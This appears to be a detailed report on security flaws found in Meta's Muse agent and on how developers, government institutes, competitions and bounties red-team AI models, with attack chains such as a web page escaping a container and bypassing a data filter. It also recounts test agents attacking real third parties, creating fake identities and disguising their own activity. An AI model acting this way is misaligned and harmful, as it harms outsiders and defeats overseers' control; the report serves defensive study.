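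A more serious report followed on 25 September. An outside researcher had told Meta, through its bug bounty programme, about a flaw that could let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. The Information broke the story, and Reuters summarised it in *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (The News International, 2026) also reported that Meta was making its warnings to users clearer. Warnings may persuade users to connect fewer accounts, but they do not protect the accounts already connected.

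In October the problem was Muse's sharing button, which put a conversation on a web page whose address contained the conversation's title and a random code. Anyone with the address could read the conversation without logging in. Some companies keep archives of the addresses that computers look up, mainly to help investigators trace phishing. The security company Claroc searched one of these archives and found more than 6,800 shared conversations without having to guess any addresses. They included a loan application, an internal sales analysis prepared for a managing director and a staff holiday schedule with names, according to KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026), a German report.

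Claroc told Meta on 8 October, and Meta had suspended sharing by 20 October, when Washenko (2026) reported it in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*. AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026) reports that Claroc later checked 40 of the pages, could no longer open any of them, and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the pages maliciously. However, suspending sharing does not remove the page titles from the archives, and a title such as "home sale budget" reveals something even when the page is gone.

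NebuSec, another security company, published the most thorough attack on 20 November. It found that opening one malicious web page could let an attacker take over a user's virtual machine. KIberblick's November article divides the attack into three steps. First, a flaw in the browser that Muse used to turn web pages into PDFs let the page run a program inside the container. Then an error in how Sentinel classified certain requests let that program send the user's conversations and memories to an outside server without approval. Finally, a flaw in the Linux kernel let the researchers escape the container, which gave them access to the stored credentials and to Sentinel.

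NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and did not reach other users' machines or the underlying server. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), NebuSec says Meta's team had fixed every flaw before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this by 21 November.

NebuSec also said that each of Muse's controls had worked as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the second step, in which Sentinel misjudged the request and let private data out. It is fairer to say that the overall design limited the damage to one virtual machine, even though two of the protections inside it failed. Sentinel ran in the same virtual machine as the agent, so an attacker who escaped from the container could also take control of the program meant to stop stolen data from leaving. KIberblick suggests that a check outside the machine would be harder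 to bypass.

### How the intervals compare with the number of users

| Disclosure | Days after launch | Users by then | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac app flaw, 21 September | 13 (4 after the app's release) | 2.5 million downloads | Within a day |
| James's file export, 22 September | 14 | Over 2.5 million downloads | Not needed to protect other users |
| Bug bounty flaw, 25 September | 17 | Over 2.5 million downloads | Clearer warning; date of any technical fix unknown |
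| Shared conversations, 20 October | 42 (30 to Claroc's report) | About 10 million accounts | Sharing suspended within 12 days of the report |
| NebuSec's attack, 20 November | 73 | Over 10 million accounts | Before publication, according to NebuSec |

The first public attack came after 13 days, much sooner than the 110-day median honeymoon for established software. The comparison is rough because few of those older products attracted so much attention so quickly or offered researchers $300,000. The Mac app's first public attack came after four days, which is closer to the record of earlier AI products. Researchers attacked Claude's computer use, for example, within two days.

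Muse's user figures don't measure how many people were at risk from each flaw. Wardle's attack required the Mac app, which had been available for only four days, and Sensor Tower's estimate does not show how many people had installed it. Even if each of Claroc's 6,800 conversations came from a different user, they would represent fewer than one account in 1,000. But Claroc's search could find only conversations whose links someone had opened and whose addresses had reached that archive, so more conversations may have been exposed.

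Fast adoption also means that a flaw can affect many people even if it is repaired quickly. Twelve days is short compared with the years it took to replace WEP, but about 10 million people had accounts when Meta suspended sharing. However, Meta runs the agents on its own computers, so it can repair all of them at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

### Most of the known flaws were ordinary ones

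Muse's flaws could have come from old software that Meta had borrowed, from new code that Meta had written, or from the model treating hostile text as an instruction. Given the history of prompt injection, one might have expected the last of these to dominate. It did not, at least among the flaws whose causes are public:

| Source of the weakness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Old software | Pre-launch flaws in Linux's virtualisation software; the browser and kernel flaws in NebuSec's attack |
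| The product's own code | The hidden setting in the Mac app; addresses that revealed shared conversations; Sentinel's misjudged requests |
| The model's handling of hostile text | None among the flaws with a published explanation |
| Unclear | The bug bounty flaw reported on 25 September |

James's export doesn't belong in this table because the instruction came from the user, but it shows that the agent would collect everything it could see and send it away when asked, which is what an attacker would want. James did not test whether instructions on a stranger's web page could have caused the same export.

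The absence of published prompt injections is weak evidence that Muse resists them. Researchers who earn a bounty for one may never describe it in public. They may also prefer to look for ordinary flaws, which tend to work every time, because hidden text changes the model's behavior only on some attempts. Meta's training and filters may have helped too, but the public record does not show how much.

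Because Muse reused Linux and the Chromium browser, attackers had the same head start that reused code gives them on other new releases. An old flaw can also do more harm in a new setting. A browser that makes PDFs is not usually a tempting target, but Muse's browser ran beside a record of its user's private life. A test that only measured how often hidden text fooled the model would have missed every flaw in the first two rows. KIberblick recommends testing agents with malicious files and web pages as well as malicious prompts, including those that reach the agent through side functions such as exports and previews.

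### Whether Meta launched too soon

Koebler's source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said that many senior engineers believed a massive data breach was inevitable. According to the source, Meta's security teams had to fix the flaws quickly and without delaying the launch. The internal post confirms the timing and the weekend work, but the claims about the quality of the fixes and the engineers' opinions come only from this one anonymous person.

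A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". Koebler acknowledges that a burst of security work before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. Meta found the worst known flaws before the public could use Muse, assigned several teams to them and restricted what a hijacked agent could reach. This work in August reduced the risk to users in September.

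The flaws found before launch also threatened far more people than those published later, because an escape from a virtual machine could have exposed other users or Meta's databases. NebuSec's attack reached only one user's machine. This is some evidence that the virtual machine's barrier held after the repairs, though The Hacker News does not describe how hard NebuSec tried to escape.

No one has reported mass harm from any of these flaws, so the source's prediction of a massive breach remains unproven. However, the product had been available for only 88 days by 5 December, and NebuSec's account does not establish whether anyone accessed users' data before the repairs. Private documents in shared conversations were available to anybody who searched the archive, although no one is known to have stolen them. A narrower criticism of Meta's schedule has more support, because the flaws in the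 sharing button and the Mac app were simple enough that more time for outside testing would probably have revealed them.

Employers may be slow to notice any harm. Muse gives its user a record of what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security staff. An employee can connect a work account without telling anyone. In VentureBeat's test, Muse wrote a row into a Google spreadsheet in nine seconds, but the account was personal, so the test did not show whether a company's controls would have detected it. The sales analysis and staff schedule in Claroc's search suggest that people were already using Muse for work.

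### Other agents in 2026

OpenAI widened access to its competing agents, called Dots, more slowly. It launched them on 29 September for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them to those paying $20 a month on 2 December, 64 days later. Muse had passed 10 million accounts within 43 days. A slower expansion exposes fewer people to flaws that researchers find in the first weeks, although subscription prices also limit the number of users for commercial reasons.

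Ordinary programming mistakes had already left agents open to attack before Muse came out. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations by separate research teams within about ten days in July, including one that used poisoned memory. In another, Manifold Security found that any extension installed in a user's browser could get Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension waited for the user to click before it ran any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click came from a person, so another extension could fake it.

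Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently. The attack exploited a missing check in ordinary code and did not require the model to misunderstand anything, but it gave an attacker the use of an agent with access to the victim's accounts. Like Wardle's attack, it required a foothold on the victim's computer.

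### Whether criminals use prompt injection

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. The criminals the NCSC described in November were running their own AI agents rather than hijacking someone else's. Attackers have also turned people's own AI tools against them, though not always by prompt injection.

In August 2025 thieves put malware into Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. The malware prompted AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to look for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then published the stolen data through the victims' own accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Because the malware was already running and sent instructions directly to the assistants, rather than hiding them in material the assistants were reading, this was not strictly prompt injection. But it shows that the kind of local attack Singleton distinguished from a remote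 one can be useful to criminals.

A month earlier, an intruder had slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud data into an official update of Amazon's Q programming assistant. Amazon said that a formatting error kept the instruction from running and that no customer lost anything. This case is also borderline because the intruder altered the product itself.

The clearest case, in February 2026, involved Cline, a programming agent. Its developers used an AI model to sort bug reports, which anyone on the internet could submit. On 9 February the researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take control of the model through text in a report and from there reach the keys used to publish Cline's updates. The developers quickly fixed the weakness but mistakenly left an exposed key active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline, which was downloaded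 about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was withdrawn.

The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent and a legitimate program, so it apparently did little direct damage, but whoever published it could have chosen a more harmful program. The attack came eight days after Khan's article. It reached people who had never submitted a bug report or opened a suspicious page, because installing an update was enough.

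## 2023 to 2026: how models are attacked by testers before release

AI developers try to find weaknesses like these before their customers do by having chosen people or programs attack a model. They then fix the weaknesses or decide to accept them. Security specialists call this red-teaming. In 2023, a few dozen invited experts did most of it. By 2026, it also included automated attackers, government teams and competitions with hundreds or thousands of entrants. Some testing continued after release because new attacks kept turning up.

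### Invited experts

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and disinformation, to look for dangerous behaviour. They spent months testing early versions of the model, including some with unfinished safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4, the company used their reports in training the model, for example by collecting extra data to teach it to refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals.

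In 2025, OpenAI also had testers attack ChatGPT Agent, a much riskier product, before release. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Engineers received the findings in time to write fixes before launch.

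Experts are useful mainly for their judgement. A biologist can tell whether an alarming answer would help someone make a weapon, which most hackers cannot do. But 110 attempts is far fewer than a popular product faces in its first hour.

### Automated attackers

Researchers have used language models to attack other language models since at least 2022. The largest documented effort is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections and described in July 2026. It was trained by reinforcement learning against several other models at once. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defending model earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing its user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

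GPT-Red can change one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result or a downloaded file. It usually receives the user's latest message and gets a limited number of practice attempts. After an attempt, it may receive a record of everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. Few criminals would see so much of a victim's session. But OpenAI's automatic checks keep the attacks realistic in another respect, by rejecting any that alter something an outsider could not reach.

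GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded in more scenarios than human competitors had in a 2025 contest. OpenAI used GPT-Red's predecessors to train each production model from GPT-5.2 onward. It used GPT-Red itself to train and evaluate GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model so far against prompt injection.

When one attacker is used for both jobs, a model may learn to resist it better than it resists others. This might help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 when Anthropic ran Gray Swan's collected attacks, although differences between the tests could also be responsible.

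### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. AISI's team includes specialists in attacking machine-learning systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The best-documented joint case for AISI and CAISI is ChatGPT Agent, and most of the details come from OpenAI, the company they tested, in its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

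From May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, meeting the company's staff about once a week. Its testers had far more access than an attacker would. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts.

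AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product and others to further training of the filters. Toward the end of the testing, finding an attack that worked on every kind of forbidden request took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got the attacker banned outside the test.

CAISI looked for ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave its team early access to learn how the product worked, but the team attacked it after release. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed harmless because of other protections. When the team combined them with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business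 day of the report.

If one team had tested only the model and another only the software, both could easily have missed this attack. Because the testing came late, customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws.

CyberScoop reported that Anthropic also gave both governments access to Claude at different stages of development and to the filter it uses against jailbreaks.

Because the agreements are voluntary, a government tester can lose its access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request reportedly covered models the companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

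### Public competitions

A competition gives many strangers the same targets and pays those who break them. Gray Swan, the security company behind the collected attacks, runs the best-known series. Its competitions sometimes include models that are not yet on sale, as one of its staff explained in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Figures for the first contest come from Gray Swan. Those for the other two come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

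| | Autumn 2024 | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chatbots | Agents | Agents reading outside material |
| Participants | 631 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Not given | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The spring 2025 contest lasted a month and used 44 fictional workplaces. In one, an attacker tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. The agents' tools were simulated so that the attacks could not harm anyone. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts from the British and American institutes settled appeals.

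Participants made every model break every kind of rule at least once. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions. The rate per attempt was only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), presumably because one session could contain several attempts. Comparing two such tests therefore requires knowing what each one counted.

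The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules with one attack per rule, and most broke nearly all of them with ten. Attacks that worked on the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

The newest comparable result comes from the late 2025 competition, whose data CAISI helped to analyse and whose findings Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Participants had three weeks and a harder task, because in nearly every scenario they had to make the agent do something harmful and then hide it from its user. In one, they had to get an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

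Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the contest ended.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a criminal would have to guess both. But most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and participants could not build up an attack over several messages.

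Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes received the full set. The organisers published only 95 attacks that had worked on an open model and failed on every closed one. They plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios because fixed tests soon go out of date. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced another challenge in its *Latest News*, with $300,000 in prizes.

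### Paid bounties

A bug bounty works like a competition with no closing date. Researchers usually have the same access as any customer, and the company pays for each new flaw and then repairs it. Meta's programme for Muse, for example, was open to selected researchers before launch and to everyone afterwards.

In 2024 Anthropic tested a new set of filters by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a later version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within a week four people had passed all eight stages of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters had changed between the tests, so the results do not contradict each other, but the later one shows that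 one version's clean record can be weak evidence that the next is secure.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. In July 2026 it tested four models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage because it suggests who could afford the attack.

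### When thousands of attacks are one attack repeated

Developers often retrain a model on every attack that worked against it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a case in which using a tool that found more attacks did not make the retrained model safer.

Researchers compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour instead of learning by trial and reward.

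The last two columns give the number of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks worked best:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and reward | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
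| Llama-3.1-8B, trial and reward | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying examples | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the more easily hijacked agent in three of the four comparisons, but this does not mean that training made the agents worse than before. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both collections helped that model, but with trial-and-reward training the larger one helped much less.

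He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs kept repeating tricks that worked, since a program can collect rewards by using the same trick on task after task. Both programs have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their program could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only a few tricks.

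To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into basic techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each program's techniques accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score should rise as long as a program keeps finding useful new techniques. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine stages.

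The evidence that larger collections of attacks can help less is still weak. One of the four gaps is eight tasks, but the other three are only one or two. The programs' attacks also differ in more than number, so something else about PISmith's attacks could explain the gaps. A more controlled experiment would train one model on all of PISmith's attacks and another on a random half of them. The finding that both programs produced repetitive attacks is better supported, although it depends on a language model's judgement and a single set of comparison attacks.

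He and colleagues also built their own program, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a technique it has not found before. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Agents trained with the full system almost always resisted ready-made attacks, but attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

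The system also kept the agents useful, which the ordinary methods often failed to do. The hardened Qwen3-4B finished 65% of normal tasks, up from 62% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained by copying examples, finished only about 16%, down from 40%. Its low hijacking rates in the table are therefore weaker evidence of security, because an agent that rarely finishes any task is also hard to misuse.

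*AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier attack programs aim for a high success rate in few tries and do not treat variety as a separate goal. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied attacks are alongside their success rate. OpenAI, however, listed variety among its aims for GPT-Red. A company that advertises thousands of successful test attacks should therefore also say how many different techniques those attacks used.

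### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 1,000 independent attempts on a new model and every one fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the probability that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

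The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed no more than about 0.3% of the time. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

By the same equation, if the rate really were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.05) of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far below that bound, so the model's chance of failing the next test may be lower than 95%. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 1,000 failed attempts, put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 at about 50%.

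The larger difficulty is that a popular product will face many more attempts than any test:

| True success rate | Chance that all 1,000 test attempts fail | Chance of a success in 1,000 more | Chance of a success in 100,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 1% | 63% |

A model with a true attack success rate of 0.01% would pass the test nine times out of ten, but 100,000 attempts would almost certainly break it. Testers would need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row to bring the upper bound on that rate down to 0.001%.

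All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If the 1,000 attempts consist of ten attacks sent 100 times each, and each attack either always works or never does, the testers have run only ten trials. The upper bound on the share of such attacks that work is then about 26% instead of 0.3%. The kind of repetition that He and colleagues found would weaken a clean result in the same way. Attackers also learn from their failures. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an attacking model that could revise its attack after each try succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

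Even 1,000 different attacks are not enough if they were all written for older models, because the bound applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. Suppose that a new model family resists every old attack, but 20% of the attacks written for it succeed. Testers using only old attacks would record no successes in 1,000 attempts, or in a million. The extra attempts would lower the calculated bound without making the model any safer.

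The text diffusion model Dream resisted nearly all the ready-made attack prompts in one study, but in another, an attack designed for diffusion models usually succeeded against it. Testers therefore need time to study how a new kind of model works and to invent attacks for it. AISI had that time when it tested OpenAI's safeguards, and CAISI needed it to see that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous.

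### A test that reached real people

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do also have to isolate it from everyone else. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which models practise hacking. In 122 runs, it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data. It had connected the models to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

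According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. The tenth was one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

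The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were correct. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people or limit internet use to downloads. AISI had also built up security debt by continuing to allow open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It admitted that it had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.

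The other five models took no such action in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they were safer than Mythos 5. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without such an action are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, which is above Mythos 5's measured rate of 21%.

Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. In tests built by a partner company, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

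AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. AISI's follow-up investigation (AISI, 2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

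Testers can simulate a model's whole environment so that none of its actions can reach a real system. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before OpenAI released it, using other language models to improvise the scenarios. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

A weakness of simulation is that a model may behave differently if it suspects the people involved are not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise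 testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

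## What a test plan for a new model family should contain

Published guidance from government institutes, the security body OWASP and model developers already covers most parts of a test plan for a new model family. Much of it bases the amount of testing on how capable a model is, so it needs some adapting for a model that works differently from the last one but is no more capable.

### What is new and what is inherited

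The plan starts with a list of what has changed in how the model generates text, what it takes in, how it reasons and remembers, and what it can act on. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting duties under EU law, similarly requires developers of the most powerful models to describe a new model's architecture and training, and how these differ from the models they already sell. Inherited parts, such as the login system, the operating system and the code that connects the model to a mailbox, need less new study. But they keep their old flaws, so the list should also include every known flaw that hasn't been fixed.

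The test plan should also state which old safety results still hold. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The EU code is stricter, letting a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed only if no known difference, including in architecture, could be expected to raise the risk. A developer with a new architecture therefore has to argue that the change is harmless before relying on old results.

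A new model family needs to be tested with both old and new attacks. Repeating old attacks shows whether a repaired weakness has come back, but it can't reveal weaknesses that the old model never had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using both to prepare GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Staff repeated every jailbreak that earlier testing had found and began a new round of attacks with their latest automated attackers. CAISI's 2025 work on agent hijacking likewise led NIST to recommend adapting attacks to each new system.

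With a new model family, old attacks are more likely to make the model look too safe, but old tests can also make a model look too capable. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second version of the test from 20 more recently published vulnerabilities. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

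Fixed tests cover only risks that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines them with monitoring during training and use, simulations of ordinary use, and auditors who search for bad behaviour. It also considers whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, a problem AISI encountered with Mythos 5.

### Testing the product, and letting outsiders test it

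OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four areas: the model, how a product uses it, the infrastructure underneath, and how the whole system behaves while running. Muse's record supports this division, since none of its flaws with a published explanation came from the model misreading hostile text. Meta's testing before launch included attacks by other agents, according to Sheasha.

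OpenAI's Dots also rely on parts outside the model. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each agent and a separate check before the agent acts. Testers need to attack these parts together with the model, because CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked only when it combined software flaws with a prompt injection.

Developers also need outsiders to repeat their most important tests. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks, but anyone who had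 seen only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests.

In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting outside assessors for longer periods. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Publication rules matter because a developer that can keep a bad result secret has less reason to act on it.

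There are too few qualified testers to give every new product months of attention. The EU code calls for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, but it exempts a developer that has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The shortage is worse for a new architecture because hardly anyone has practice attacking it. A developer can ease the problem by having experts test what is new while automated attackers repeat the old tests.

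### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

A stop condition is a finding that a company has agreed in advance will halt a release. AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) has developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then collect evidence about them. If a company waits for the results before setting its stop conditions, it will be judging those results with a launch date already set.

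The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains two such conditions. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

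OpenAI applied the second condition to GPT-6 Astra before it was sure the model qualified. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It confirmed the classification on 1 September. It is sensible for a stop condition to apply before a model is confirmed to be dangerous, because proof may come late.

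The word "sufficiently" still leaves a lot to judgement, and everyone who makes that judgement works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders. The leaders can reject the advice, but a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

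Such thresholds would miss many problems with a new family. A text diffusion assistant of modest ability would never reach the High or Critical threshold, yet it might give its user's emails to anyone who asked in the right way. Its developer needs additional stop conditions based on how well the product resists attack.

Some of OpenAI's newer checks come closer to this. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes alignment tests that could prevent the company's own staff from getting access to a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Such early checks make sense for agents, which can do harm on a company's own network long before customers see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly divides protection into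 stages for research, internal use and public use.

### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

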